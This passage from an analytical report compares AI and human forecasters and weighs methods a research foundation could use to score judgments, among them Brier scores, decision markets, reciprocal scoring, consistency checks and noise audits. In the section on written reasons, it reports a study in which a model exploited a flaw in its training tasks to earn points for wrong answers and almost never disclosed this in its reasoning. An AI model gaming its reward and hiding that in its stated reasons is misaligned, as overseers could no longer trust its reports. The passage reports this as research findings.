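|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | 54% |
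| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | 55% |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | 50% |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | 49% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 59% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 60% |

The p-value for the summer implies a margin of error of about 6 points either way, so either side could still have a modest lead. The professionals looked somewhat better as individuals, since four of the ten beat every bot.

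AI systems have also done well in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal tournament. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that on 20 August, with the summer tournament still running, a bot called laertes was first and AI systems held five of the top ten places. In September, Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026) reported that an AI had won the cup for the first time. De Neufville, a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, compares these tournament results to exhibition results. With many entrants and few questions, winning depends partly on luck.

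### A human score from 2024

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services, disputed the institute's announcement within days. Its *Not So Fast* objects mainly that AI systems that keep improving are being compared with forecasts that people made once, in July 2024. Those people also worked largely alone and hardly updated their answers, whereas superforecasters normally argue in teams and revise. The company has an interest in the result, but the institute had listed the first of these objections among its own caveats. It wrote that the comparison relies on a statistical extrapolation that becomes less reliable over time, that the results may shift as more questions resolve, and that they fit parity better than an AI lead. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

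The adjustment for difficulty can also mislead readers of the published index. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, found that the superforecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3 in April to 75.6 in August, although their forecasts hadn't changed. The index depends on how hard the whole pool of questions is, and the pool had become harder. Over the same period, the best AI's index rose from 75.8 to 76.6. Because a harder pool lowers everyone's index, the best AI in August was a good deal better than the best AI in April. Someone reading only the published figures would think that people had got worse and AI had barely improved.

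Most of this dispute doesn't apply to Metaculus, because its professionals and bots answer the same questions in the same season. Its results and ForecastBench's both suggest rough parity, and together they are better evidence for it than either would be alone.

### The price in the prompt

ForecastBench shows forecasters the market's price for each market question, so a system can do well by repeating that price. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* quotes the test's managers as saying that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given and matched them exactly on 26 of 122 questions.

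Dominus worked out what copying is worth on the index for market questions:

| Forecaster | Index on market questions |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's baseline models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Anyone who submits the price unchanged | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi AI's system | 76.6 |

Of 527 sets of forecasts, 442 were significantly worse than the price, and none was significantly better after a correction for the number of tests. The superforecasters and Cassi's system came closest. Both pass a significance test without that correction, and Dominus thinks it is fair to judge them by that test because other people had singled them out before the analysis.

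The superforecasters saw the market prices too, so the prices didn't give AI an unfair advantage. But without the prices, the baseline models barely beat guessing 50%. A system whose accuracy comes mostly from adjusting a price that thousands of traders have already worked out may do much worse on the foundation's 200 applications, none of which has a market price.

Specialised systems do their own research, and some evidence suggests that this can substitute for access to the market price. When Wang and colleagues backtested models with prediction-market sites blocked, the leading ones roughly matched the market, though on only 54 questions. But when the Financial Times tested an AI on the Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions, it did no better or worse than the market. Good Judgment quotes the system's own explanation that it had relied heavily on market-based trackers.

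*The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) reports a company founder's claim that the company's AI turned $35 into $2 million on a prediction market in seven months. Such a return would require much more than copying market prices, but people whose systems lost money have less reason to mention their results at a conference.

### A better score and a worse decision

A better Brier score doesn't guarantee better decisions. Even if the best AI forecasts as well as the best people, the foundation would still want to know whether better forecasts improve decisions.

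Suppose a warehouse floods in 10% of years, ruining $100,000 of stock each time. Moving the stock upstairs for the year costs $5,000, or 5% of the loss, so it is worth doing whenever the chance of a flood is above 5%. One forecaster says 4% every year and another says 20%. By the formula above, their Brier scores are 0.06² + 0.09 = 0.094 and 0.10² + 0.09 = 0.100, so the first is more accurate. But an owner who follows the first forecaster never moves the stock and loses $10,000 a year on average, while one who follows the second moves it every year and spends only $5,000.

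The forecaster who says 20% is further from the truth but on the right side of 5%. For an owner with different costs, the more accurate forecaster may be the better one to follow:

| Cost of moving the stock | Average yearly loss, following "4%" | Average yearly loss, following "20%" |
|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| $5,000 | $10,000 | $5,000 |
| $15,000 | $10,000 | $15,000 |
| $30,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 |

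If we average over owners whose costs are spread evenly from $0 to $100,000, the forecaster with the lower Brier score always does better. The Brier score is therefore a sensible measure for a public forecaster with many different users, but only one row of the table is relevant to an organisation with one decision to make.

Research funding is a hard case for forecasting scores because small chances matter so much. If a grant costs $1 million and a breakthrough is worth $20 million, a foundation should fund any project with more than a 5% chance of a breakthrough. Suppose an AI gives 4% to projects whose true chance is 8%. The mistake adds only 0.0016 to its average Brier score on those projects, but a foundation relying on its forecasts would reject all of them. ForecastBench scores provide little evidence about this sort of error. Dominus found that half of the benchmark's market questions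 have a price within five percentage points of 0% or 100%, where an error that matters to a decision may hardly affect the score.

The foundation could instead score forecasters in money, adding up what it would have gained by following each one. That measures the right thing, but it wastes data, because only projects where one forecaster is above 5% and the other is below it affect the comparison. It also requires putting a value on a breakthrough, and the specialists disagree about that value.

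### Rate cuts and recessions

The warehouse owner can't cause a flood, but some decisions can change the event being forecast. The forecaster then has to say what would happen under each option, usually with a conditional forecast, which gives the probability of an event given that some action is taken. These forecasts can lead to the wrong decision even when they are perfectly accurate.

Take 100 economies, 50 weak and 50 strong. Central banks cut interest rates in 40 of the weak ones and 10 of the strong ones. A cut lowers the risk of recession in both groups, from 50% to 40% in weak economies and from 10% to 5% in strong ones. The expected numbers of recessions are:

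| | Rates cut | Rates not cut |
|---|---|---|
| Weak economies | 16 of 40 (40%) | 5 of 10 (50%) |
| Strong economies | 0.5 of 10 (5%) | 4 of 40 (10%) |
| All | 16.5 of 50 (33%) | 9 of 50 (18%) |

A forecaster who can't tell weak economies from strong ones gets the best available Brier score by forecasting a 33% chance of recession if the bank cuts rates and 18% if it doesn't. A bank that read these forecasts as the effects of its decision would stop cutting rates, even though 30% of the economies would have a recession if no bank cut, compared with 22.5% if every bank did.

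In potential-outcomes notation, the conditional forecasts estimate the average of Y(1) among economies where the bank cut and the average of Y(0) among economies where it didn't. Estimating the effect requires averaging both outcomes over the same economies. The comparisons differ here because a cut is evidence that the economy is weak. A forecaster who already knew that an economy was weak would forecast 40% and 50%, and the difference would be the true effect.

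The trouble therefore arises when the decision maker responds to something the forecaster doesn't know. This would happen if the foundation's committee interviews applicants and the AI sees only their proposals. If the AI is asked how likely a project is to succeed if the committee funds it, it should give a higher probability than it would from the proposal alone, because funding would mean that the interview had gone well. That probability may be an excellent forecast, but it overstates what the grant would achieve.

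Unconditional forecasts have a different fault, which is that a useful warning can score badly. Suppose an AI warns that a trial has an 80% chance of recruiting too few patients, so the foundation pays for a second hospital and the trial recruits enough. The warning was useful, but the AI receives a penalty of 0.64 on that question. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) calls a forecast that makes itself wrong a self-defeating prophecy, and examines conditional forecasts as a way to avoid the problem. The AI could have said "80% if you add no hospital", but the foundation did add one, so nobody can score that forecast. The paper also distinguishes being correct about conditions that can occur from being correct about counterfactual ones, which nobody observes.

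*The Social World Model Evaluation Gap* (2026) deals with forecasts of how people respond to an AI's actions. It calls for tests in which the system or the experimenter chooses the action, rather than tests that take actions from recorded conversations. Even then, if the system follows a fixed policy, the results can be used to test forecasts about the actions it takes, but not to compare those actions with ones it never takes.

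### Letting chance decide a few cases

In a decision market, traders bet on how each option would turn out, and the organisation takes the option with the best price. The market refunds bets on the other options, which gives traders a reason to lie about what they expect, even though the market seems like a way to make them answer the decision maker's question.

Suppose the foundation will fund either project A or project B. The market puts their chances of success at 50% and 79%, but one trader knows the true chances are 75% and 80%. The market pays traders for improving the Brier score, so moving a price from r to the true probability p earns (r − p)² on average.

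- If the trader honestly corrects both prices, B wins. The bet on A is refunded, and the trader expects to earn (0.80 − 0.79)² = 0.0001.
- If the trader corrects A to 75% but pushes B down to 70%, A wins. The bad bet on B is refunded, and the trader expects to earn (0.75 − 0.50)² = 0.0625.

The lie earns 625 times as much and gets the worse project funded.

Randomising a small share of decisions removes the incentive to misreport. Suppose the foundation funds the market's favourite with probability 95% and the other project with probability 5%, then divides a trader's gain or loss on the funded project by the probability that it would be funded. A bet on either project then has the same average payoff as if that project were certain to be funded. An honest trader earns 0.0625 + 0.0001 = 0.0626 on average. A trader who talks B down earns 0.0625 − 0.0099 = 0.0526, because they now lose money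 on the false price.

Deciding some cases by coin flip also fixes the problem with the rate cuts. In those cases, weak economies are as likely to get a cut as strong ones, so the best forecasts are 22.5% and 30%, and the difference between them is the true effect of a cut. Scoring forecasters only on those cases rewards them for answering the question the bank cares about.

The drawback is that the organisation must be willing to choose the option it believes is worse, and will sometimes have to. For two projects whose chances of success differ by five percentage points, a 5% chance of funding the worse one lowers the average chance of success by only a quarter of a point. For a central bank in a crisis, or a government considering a war, even a 1% chance of the wrong choice would be intolerable. Dividing by small probabilities also makes the scores noisy, because a bet on an option with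 a 5% chance of being chosen rarely counts, but is multiplied by twenty when it does.

Randomizing a small share of decisions also yields evidence slowly. If the foundation tossed a coin to decide 5% of its 200 applications each year, it would learn from about five funded and five declined projects a year. Suppose a grant doubles a team's chance of success from 20% to 40%. Confirming even that large an effect would take about 82 funded and 82 declined projects, or 16 years of coin tosses, plus the ten-year wait for outcomes.

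The lottery over the 30 disputed applications is better because it randomises three times as many cases and does little harm, since nobody knows which of the 30 deserve the money. Before the draw, the committee and the AI could each write down every project's chance of success with the grant and without it. Each year, the foundation could then score the with-grant forecasts for the 15 funded projects and the without-grant forecasts for the other 15, provided that it keeps track of the teams it turns down.

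### AI systems and conditional questions

Prediction markets have been slow to offer conditional questions, partly because refunds are a nuisance and few people want to bet on such questions. An AI can answer any number of them, and several companies already sell this service.

There is little evidence that AI systems answer conditional questions well. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested this about a year earlier and found AI systems significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, apparently because they hadn't fully grasped the concept. The experts Alexander spoke to expected gradual improvement. They thought AI systems were still worse than top superforecasters on conditional questions, and wouldn't guess whether the systems were better than the average intelligent person. The institute was working on a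 better measurement.

Those experts also suggested a way to estimate effects from conditional forecasts. An AI could forecast separately for weak and strong economies, then add further facts, such as whether there is a war. Ten yes-or-no facts give 1,024 combinations, which is too many for a panel of people but manageable for an AI. If recession remains less likely after a cut within each combination, the cut probably helps. At least one company does something like this, but nobody has published a study of how well it works. Like reweighting past decisions, the method fails if the decision maker was responding to something those facts don't cover.

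Games can supply the missing answers, as in the Freeciv tests. *CivWorldBench* (2026) calculates a model's predicted effect of a change by subtracting its forecast for the original game from its forecast for the same game with that one change. It includes placebos, changes that should make no difference, to catch models that alter their forecasts merely because they were told something had changed. The measured effect of a change is still noisy, because even a trivial edit can shift the game's sequence of random numbers, so one replay may differ from the original for reasons unrelated to the change.

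### Questions that resolve in time

A contest needs questions that resolve soon and can't be argued over afterwards. The questions in Metaculus's spring contest resolved within about five months. ForecastBench's questions have horizons from a week to ten years, but Good Judgment pointed out in April that few had resolved, mostly those with the shortest horizons. ForecastBench also uses only yes-or-no questions, whereas Good Judgment's clients usually want a range of possibilities with reasons.

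"Will the team post a paper by next June?" would make a good contest question, but the foundation needs to know whether the work will change how doctors treat the disease. A forecaster's record on the first question is a kind of surrogate for skill at the second, and it could mislead as early citations did. Good Judgment argues that AI has a structural advantage on questions with plenty of data, clear base rates and quick feedback. That argument may be self-serving, but the Forecasting Research Institute regards market questions as a better test of human-like skill for much the same reason.

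There is little direct evidence about long-range accuracy, for people or for AI. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock and colleagues (2023) examined forecasts from 1988 and 1997 about the spread of nuclear weapons and changes to national borders over the following 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists beat generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders, and accuracy declined faster on borders. So some people can forecast further ahead than others on some subjects. But Tetlock and colleagues chose subjects on which change is rare and slow, to give the forecasters a fair chance, so the results may not apply to a foundation that funds new research, which is mostly betting on change.

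According to Alexander, top human and AI forecasters have underestimated the speed of AI progress every year. Alexander's example is from summer 2026, when they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year. A single miss like this would prove nothing, since events given a 5% chance should happen one time in twenty, but repeated errors in the same direction suggest that forecasting methods that work elsewhere fail when the past is a poor guide.

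Nobody can yet test how well today's AI systems forecast ten years ahead. They might do well, because careful use of base rates is a large part of long-range forecasting and AI systems are good at that. One attempt to avoid the delay is reciprocal scoring, which grades forecasters against other forecasts without waiting for the event.

### Finding the options

Contest organisers write the questions, so a forecasting score doesn't measure whether the forecaster would have thought to ask them. Thinking of what to ask, including which plans to consider, is often most of the work in strategy. Suppose a company is considering three plans that would bring in $5 million, $7 million and $8 million. A perfect forecaster would pick the $8 million plan. A mediocre forecaster who thought of a fourth plan worth $20 million would be far more useful, even if they underestimated it by half, because they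 would still value it at $10 million and choose it.

Good Judgment reports that in its trials AI systems wrote poor forecasting questions on complex topics. The systems assumed data that didn't exist, left it unclear how a question would resolve, and missed the political context that would make the answer useful. These were informal tests by a company that sells the same work done by people, and models have improved since April. Still, the company knew of no benchmark that measured this skill.

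De Neufville is more hopeful. The probability of one event is of little use to a decision maker, who also needs to know why the event is likely, what would make it less likely and how the alternatives compare. Asking a panel of people about every alternative is usually too slow and expensive. An AI can do in half an hour the research that would take de Neufville a week, so it could work through hundreds of variations on a plan.

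That speed may also be why AI forecasts so well. De Neufville used to think hard-to-explain judgment was central to forecasting, but now suspects people rely on it largely because they lack the time for full analysis. If so, AI systems may have matched superforecasters by doing more research, without better judgment about what is worth researching. The foundation would benefit from that research whoever makes the decision. But if it asked an AI to devise hundreds of new programmes and forecast the results of each, the programmes with the best forecasts would tend to be those the AI had overestimated. A good record on questions that other people wrote wouldn't show how large those overestimates were.

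Harford describes a benefit of scenario planning that no accuracy score measures. It brings experts and decision makers together to think through what could happen, and they may learn more from the exercise than from the final numbers. A committee that is simply given a probability for each of its 200 applications misses that exercise, and may be less likely to notice that a better application could still be written.

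## Scores that need no outcome

Every forecasting score described so far requires someone to find out what happened. Other scores compare a person's or an AI's answers only with other answers, or with the written reasons for them. An organisation can calculate these scores within days, even for counterfactual outcomes, but a wrong judgment can still score well.

### Predicting another panel

Reciprocal scoring rewards forecasters for predicting another group's forecasts. Suppose two separate panels estimate how many percentage points a grant would add to a project's chance of success, and panel B's median answer is 20. A member of panel A who answered 18 gets a penalty of (18 − 20)² = 4, and one who answered 10 gets a penalty of 100. Members of panel B get penalties in the same way, based on panel A's median, and the members with the smallest penalties win prizes.

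*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) explains why scoring forecasters on how well they predict another panel's median could produce honest answers. If a forecaster expects the other panel to research the question carefully and report what it finds, their best guess at its median is their own best estimate of the truth. But everyone could also answer zero, or give the first figure from a web search, and nobody would gain by being the only one to answer differently. In the paper's simplest model, these low-effort solutions disappear once everybody knows that at least one forecaster always does the research. Karger and colleagues therefore recruit people with strong track records.

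In a fuller model, each forecaster gives weight α to being right and weight π to the prize. The best report is then

(α × own estimate + π × expected average of the others) / (α + π).

People's own estimates usually match the answers they expect from others, but not when they have private knowledge. Suppose a specialist knows from unpublished work that the grant would add 40 points, and expects everyone else to answer 20. If the prize for matching others counts three times as much as accuracy, the specialist reports (40 + 3 × 20)/4 = 25. Karger and colleagues suggest large panels, in which somebody else probably knows the same thing, but that doesn't help when only one person knows it.

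A June 2021 experiment tested the method on ten questions that would soon have answers, such as the price of oil and the temperature in Sydney on 30 June. The 1,284 participants were randomly divided into three groups, and each group was offered five prizes of $100. Another 17 people, all superforecasters, were also given the same questions. The errors below are in standard deviations from the lottery group's average, and lower is better.

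| Group | People | Median error, best guesses | Median error, full range of forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prizes drawn by lot | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Prizes for matching the superforecasters | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Prizes for accuracy | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 |

The two incentives worked equally well for best guesses. Paying for accuracy worked slightly better for the full range, where people also stated how high and low the figure might go (p = 0.03).

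Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, objects that these people were predicting the answers of superforecasters, who were much better than they were, so they had good reason to treat those answers as close to the truth. Two ordinary panels predicting each other's answers would not have that reason. Lehmann reviewed more than 25 ways of rewarding answers that nobody can check, and found the evidence too weak to recommend any of them yet. In one experiment with a related method, online workers soon learned to coordinate on false answers that paid better, while workers paid a flat fee were more truthful.

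In their second study, Karger and colleagues had two evenly matched teams predict each other's forecasts. In August 2020 the teams, each made up of a dozen proven forecasters, estimated how many Americans would die of COVID-19 that year, first as things stood and then under each of 13 policies. They had to assume that the government imposed the policy at once and that nothing else changed. This avoids the problem in the interest-rate example, where a cut was itself a sign of a weak economy. The teams' rankings of the policies had a correlation of 0.83. They expected a package of compulsory masks, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order to save the most lives, over 40,000.

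Nobody can check that figure, but the forecast of deaths without a new policy was easier to check. The median forecast was 280,000, and the country reported almost 379,000. The forecasters' shared error was more than twice the effect of the strongest policy. Their ranking of the policies could still be right, and some later studies agree with parts of it, though several found only weak evidence for stay-at-home orders. Agreement between the teams adds little evidence, because both could read the same epidemiological models. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* points out that even matching the best published study wouldn't be very impressive, since forecasters could have looked it up.

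### When both panels are wrong together

Reciprocal scoring penalises forecasters for being right when the other panel is wrong. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 superforecasters and subject experts about threats to humanity and the progress of AI. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the superforecasters had given AI systems a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, when they did reach it. If the penalty is the squared difference between two probabilities, a forecaster who had said 60% would have received a penalty of 0.33 when scored against the superforecasters and 0.16 when scored against the outcome. A forecaster who had also said 2.3% would have received no penalty against the superforecasters and 0.95 against the outcome.

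The participants also predicted one another's forecasts. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), the superforecasters in the top fifth at this task put the risk of human extinction by 2100 at 0.4%, while those in the bottom fifth put it at 7%. The top fifth may have understood the opposing arguments better, which would be a reason to trust their lower estimate, or they may just have had a good sense of what most people would answer. Accuracy on the questions settled so far doesn't help to decide, because it had almost no correlation with beliefs about long-term risks.

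Shared error is most severe when the forecasters are copies of one model. Suppose a project has a 30% chance of success, and a model's answers scatter by about 5 points around 70%. If two teams of ten copies try to predict each other's median, each copy will typically be off by about 5 points. That is an excellent score, although all twenty forecasts are about 40 points too high. The copies can get it without colluding, by answering as they normally would.

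Mixing models from different companies helps, but *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models share more of their errors when they come from the same developer and also when they are more accurate. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten AI graders. By the standard formula, n graders whose errors have correlation ρ are equivalent to n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones, so ten are equivalent to about 3.5 and a hundred would be equivalent to 4.6. Hossain and colleagues recommend estimating the shared errors from a small set of trusted examples, but the foundation has no such examples for ten-year impact.

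Comparing models' answers with one another can still be informative when the models differ in ability. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) tested peer prediction, a relative of reciprocal scoring, on language models. Scores rose with accuracy across subjects, and larger models generally scored higher.

### Answers that contradict each other

A forecaster who gives a 60% chance of rain tomorrow and a 60% chance of no rain has made a mistake, whether or not it rains. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, turned this idea into a test for AI systems whose answers people can't grade. The tester finds questions whose true answers must be related in a known way, asks each one separately, and checks whether the replies fit that relationship. If they don't, at least one is wrong, though the test can't show which.

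GPT-4 did poorly when researchers tested whether its forecasts were consistent with each other. In 10.9% of cases, its probabilities for an event and its opposite added up to more than 120% or less than 80%. It seriously violated Bayes' rule, which links the chance of A given B to the chance of B given A, in 58.8% of cases. The researchers also had the weaker GPT-3.5 make bail decisions for 1,560 defendants. In 78 cases, it refused bail but granted it after the researchers made the defendant's criminal record worse.

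Fluri and colleagues also tested Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays far better than any human. Rotating or mirroring a board with no pawns or castling doesn't change who is winning, but doing so changed Leela's valuation by more than 0.25, on a scale from −1 to 1, in 0.6% of such positions. An AI can therefore be inconsistent and still be much better than the people it would replace.

One way to measure a contradiction between forecasts is to calculate the sure profit someone could make by betting against the forecaster. Suppose the forecaster must buy or sell tickets that pay $1 if an event happens, priced at their stated probabilities. If they give 50% to an event and 60% to its opposite, they will pay $1.10 for the two tickets, and exactly one will pay out $1. The seller makes 10 cents whatever happens, and a larger profit would mean a worse contradiction. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues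 (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, used a refined version of this measure, and a second statistical one, to test whether consistent forecasters are also accurate.

They gave ten kinds of check to forecasters built on eight language models and compared the results with the forecasters' Brier scores. With all the checks combined, the correlation between contradiction and inaccuracy was between 0.49 and 0.85, depending on the questions and the measure. Models' scores on a general knowledge exam predicted accuracy less well, with correlations of 0.38 and 0.55. The best single check tested whether the chance of P, times the chance of Q given P, equals the chance of both, and its correlation reached 0.92. For the check on opposites, the correlation was as low as −0.36, meaning that less consistent forecasters tended to be more accurate.

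These correlations come from models that had not been trained to pass the checks. A forecaster who always answers 50% passes seven of the ten without knowing anything about the questions. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's forecasts to remove certain contradictions, those contradictions shrank, but accuracy and results on other checks didn't reliably improve.

Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, use an election example to explain the difficulty. Suppose a model gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least one point and a 50% chance of winning by at least five. These forecasts can't both be right, and the obvious repair is to change both to 45%. If the true chances are 50% and 40%, both forecasts improve. If they are 40% and 30%, the first forecast was already right and the repair makes it wrong.

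Their solution was to train a small model to read the forecasts for a group of related questions, along with the reasoning behind each, and reconcile them. They tested it on 1,587 ForecastBench questions:

| Method | Change in Brier score | Change in contradictions |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model that reads the reasoning | −9.3% | −82% to −90% |
| Smallest mathematical adjustment that removes all contradictions | −2.8% | −100% |
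| Untrained model asked to reconcile the forecasts | +4.0% | −100% |

Two of the methods left no contradictions, but one of those two made the forecasts less accurate. The most accurate method left some contradictions. Its training had also rewarded accuracy on questions with known results, so consistency alone didn't produce its gain in accuracy.

The size of a contradiction is also a poor guide to the size of the error. Chen and Li (2026), in *Probability Contracts*, invented 1,000 small populations for which they could calculate exact probabilities, then asked models about the same event in two ways. In one case the exact answer was 69%, but the model gave 84% when asked about the event directly and 97% when asked to choose between two options. Two answers 13 points apart must be wrong by at least 6.5 points on average, but these were wrong by 21. Across the models tested, most of them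 small, such gaps revealed only 11% to 52% of the error. The rest came from both answers being wrong in the same direction.

*Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) uses classical theorems to show what perfect consistency would establish. If nobody can make a sure profit by betting against a set of probabilities, some coherent view of the world fits them. If choices under uncertainty satisfy the right rules, some set of beliefs and goals explains them. Andrews adds that the beliefs and goals "could be terrible", so a perfect score doesn't show that the decisions are good. In an earlier experiment that Andrews cites, GPT-3.5 scored above 0.997 out of 1 for the consistency of its choices within a budget, higher than people scored in comparable experiments.

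The foundation could run such checks on its own questions. For example, a project's chance of producing an approved drug can't be higher than its chance of reaching a clinical trial. Comparing the AI with the committee is harder, because each question can go to a fresh copy of the AI, while the committee remembers its earlier answers and can make later ones consistent with them.

### Like cases and different cases

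A noise audit measures how much judges differ on identical cases. *Noise* (Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, 2021) describes one at an insurance company. Underwriters independently set premiums for the same customers, and the auditors calculated the difference between each pair of quotes as a percentage of the pair's average, so quotes of $8,000 and $12,000 differ by 40%. Executives expected a typical difference of about 10%, but it was 55%.

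The link with accuracy is arithmetic. If a group of judges is too high or too low by some amount on average (its bias), and individual judgments scatter around that average (its noise), then

average squared error = bias² + noise².

Reducing noise therefore always reduces error if the bias stays the same, and measuring noise doesn't require knowing the right answers. But an audit can't detect bias. A committee with no bias and noise of 3 points has an average squared error of 9, while an AI that is always exactly 5 points too high has no noise but an average squared error of 25.

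The psychologists David Weiss and James Shanteau devised an index that adds a second requirement. A good judge should give the same case the same score each time, and should also give different cases different scores. The Cochran-Weiss-Shanteau index, also named after the statistician William Cochran, divides the variance of the judge's average scores across cases by the variance of repeated scores for the same case. Some versions multiply this by the number of repeats, but the judges' ranking stays the same. The judge has to score every case at least twice.

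In this example, we know the true merit of four proposals. One judge scores them by reading them carefully, and another by counting the words in each title.

| Proposal | True merit | Careful reader's two scores | Title counter's two scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1, 3 | 4, 4 |
| B | 4 | 5, 3 | 8, 8 |
| C | 6 | 5, 7 | 2, 2 |
| D | 8 | 9, 7 | 6, 6 |

The careful reader's averages are 2, 4, 6 and 8. Their variance is 6.7 and the variance between repeated scores is 2, so the index is 3.3. The title counter's averages also have a variance of 6.7, but the repeated scores never differ, so the index is infinite. The title counter gets the higher index, even though the careful reader's averages match true merit exactly and the title counter's have no correlation with it.

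Weiss and Shanteau reanalysed earlier studies, including one of auditors, and found that recognised experts generally scored higher on the index than less experienced people. But in studies in Meehl's tradition, experience made little difference to how well people did against a formula, so the index's link to experience and reputation is fairly weak evidence that it measures accuracy.

Both measures overrate software. A program that always gives identical text the same score has an infinite index if it scores any two cases differently, and an audit of its copies would find no noise. A more useful test is to change something irrelevant, such as the order of the paragraphs or the applicant's name, and check whether the score changes. The foundation could test human reviewers the same way by sending the two versions to different panels.

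### Reading the reasons

Process review scores how someone reached a decision. Before anyone knows the results, the foundation could ask the committee and the AI to write down which options they considered, what evidence they looked for, how likely they think success is and what would change their minds. Reviewers then give points for each item. This fits the idea of decision quality well, because luck can't affect a record written before the outcome.

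*The Case for Behavioral Strategy* (Lovallo and Sibony, 2010) offers some evidence that process matters. In its survey of managers about 1,048 major business decisions, the quality of the process explained about six times as much of the variation in results as the amount of analysis did. But the managers already knew how the decisions had turned out. Given the outcome bias that Baron and Hershey found, some probably remembered the discussion as better than it was because the decision had worked.

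A checklist is also easy to satisfy without thinking any better. If it asks for five options, an AI can add four that nobody would choose with almost no effort. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) suggest having top forecasters predict one another's judgments of how insightful an explanation is. This would remove the need for a checklist, but it would again reward explanations that appeal to the panel.

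The deeper problem is that written reasons may not be what caused the choice. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Nisbett and Wilson describe asking shoppers to pick the best of four identical pairs of stockings. Shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None gave position as a reason, and nearly all denied that it could have mattered. In 2005, Johansson, Hall and colleagues asked people which of two faces they found more attractive, then secretly handed them the other photograph. Most didn't notice, and many gave reasons for choosing the face they had rejected.

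Researchers can test language models in a similar way. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) tested reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer. The researchers gave the models the same questions with and without a hint. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had presumably caused the switch. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of such cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. The researchers also trained a model on tasks with a flaw that let it earn points for wrong answers. It learned to exploit the flaw almost every time, but in most of the tasks its written reasoning mentioned this less than 2% of the time. Newer models have since replaced these, and their rates may be quite different.

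A forecaster's stated reasons can be useful even when they aren't what led to the forecast. When Yuan and colleagues removed the reasoning from their model's input, the model's improvement in Brier score fell from 9.3% to 2.7%, so the reasoning evidently contained information about the events.

The foundation can also test a stated reason. If an AI says it rejected a proposal because the sample was too small, someone can double the sample, leave everything else unchanged and give the new version to a fresh copy of the AI. If that copy rejects it for some other reason, sample size was probably not decisive. This test is much harder to run on a committee that has already read the proposal.

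### What a bad score proves

Consistency checks can rule out particular answers with certainty, because a contradiction is an error whatever happens later. High noise can be grounds for rejecting a judge's scores as a whole. If a judge scores the same applications twice and the two sets of scores correlate at 0.25, neither set can correlate with eventual impact at more than √0.25 = 0.5, provided that the random part of the scores is unrelated to impact. Process review can rule out a choice that rests on something false, such as a dataset that doesn't exist, but a thin record may only mean that a good judge didn't write much down. A low reciprocal score is the weakest of these grounds for rejection, because the forecaster may be the only one who is right.

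A good score can't show that a person or an AI decides well, because none of the four methods uses the results. Suppose an AI gets perfect marks on all four for the foundation's 200 applications. It would be an excellent adviser if the projects it rated highly succeeded, but worse than a lottery if they failed and the rest succeeded. Its marks would be the same in both cases, because the files, the AI's answers and reasons, and the other panel's forecasts would be the same.

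The foundation would have to run the same tests on the committee before rejecting an AI in the committee's favour. It could still use the tests to discard a version of the AI whose verdict depends on the order of the paragraphs, before that version decides any grants.

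## Inferring quality on unmeasured tasks from measured ones

The foundation can't score its own choices, but researchers have scored scientists and AI systems on many other tasks. An AI that proves theorems and forecasts as well as superforecasters might also choose grants well. Anyone who concludes this is inferring quality on an unmeasured task from measured ones, and so is anyone who trusts a committee because its members have run good laboratories.

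### Losing wherever anyone checks

*Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1989) reviewed nearly 100 comparisons from the social sciences and found that a formula did at least as well as the professionals in virtually all of them. If a profession has lost or tied on almost every task that anyone has checked, the natural guess is that it would lose or tie on the unchecked ones too. Otherwise, the tasks where humans are better would have to be the same ones that nobody has measured. People who want to keep a job can always say that its outcomes are unmeasurable. This is often true, but the same argument would equally protect an astrologer or a bad AI system that already had the job.

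In a rough example from Grove and Meehl, 20 studies test five clinicians each, and one or two of the 100 clinicians beat the formula. A clinician who claims to beat it is therefore claiming to be in the top 1% or 2%, and Grove and Meehl thought nobody was entitled to claim that without data. When clinicians objected that a formula from another clinic might not suit their patients, Grove and Meehl replied that clinicians bring habits from other places too, so their judgment may transfer just as badly. The same applies to the foundation's scientists, who mostly learned to judge experiments in their own fields, not to compare a vaccine trial with a theorem.

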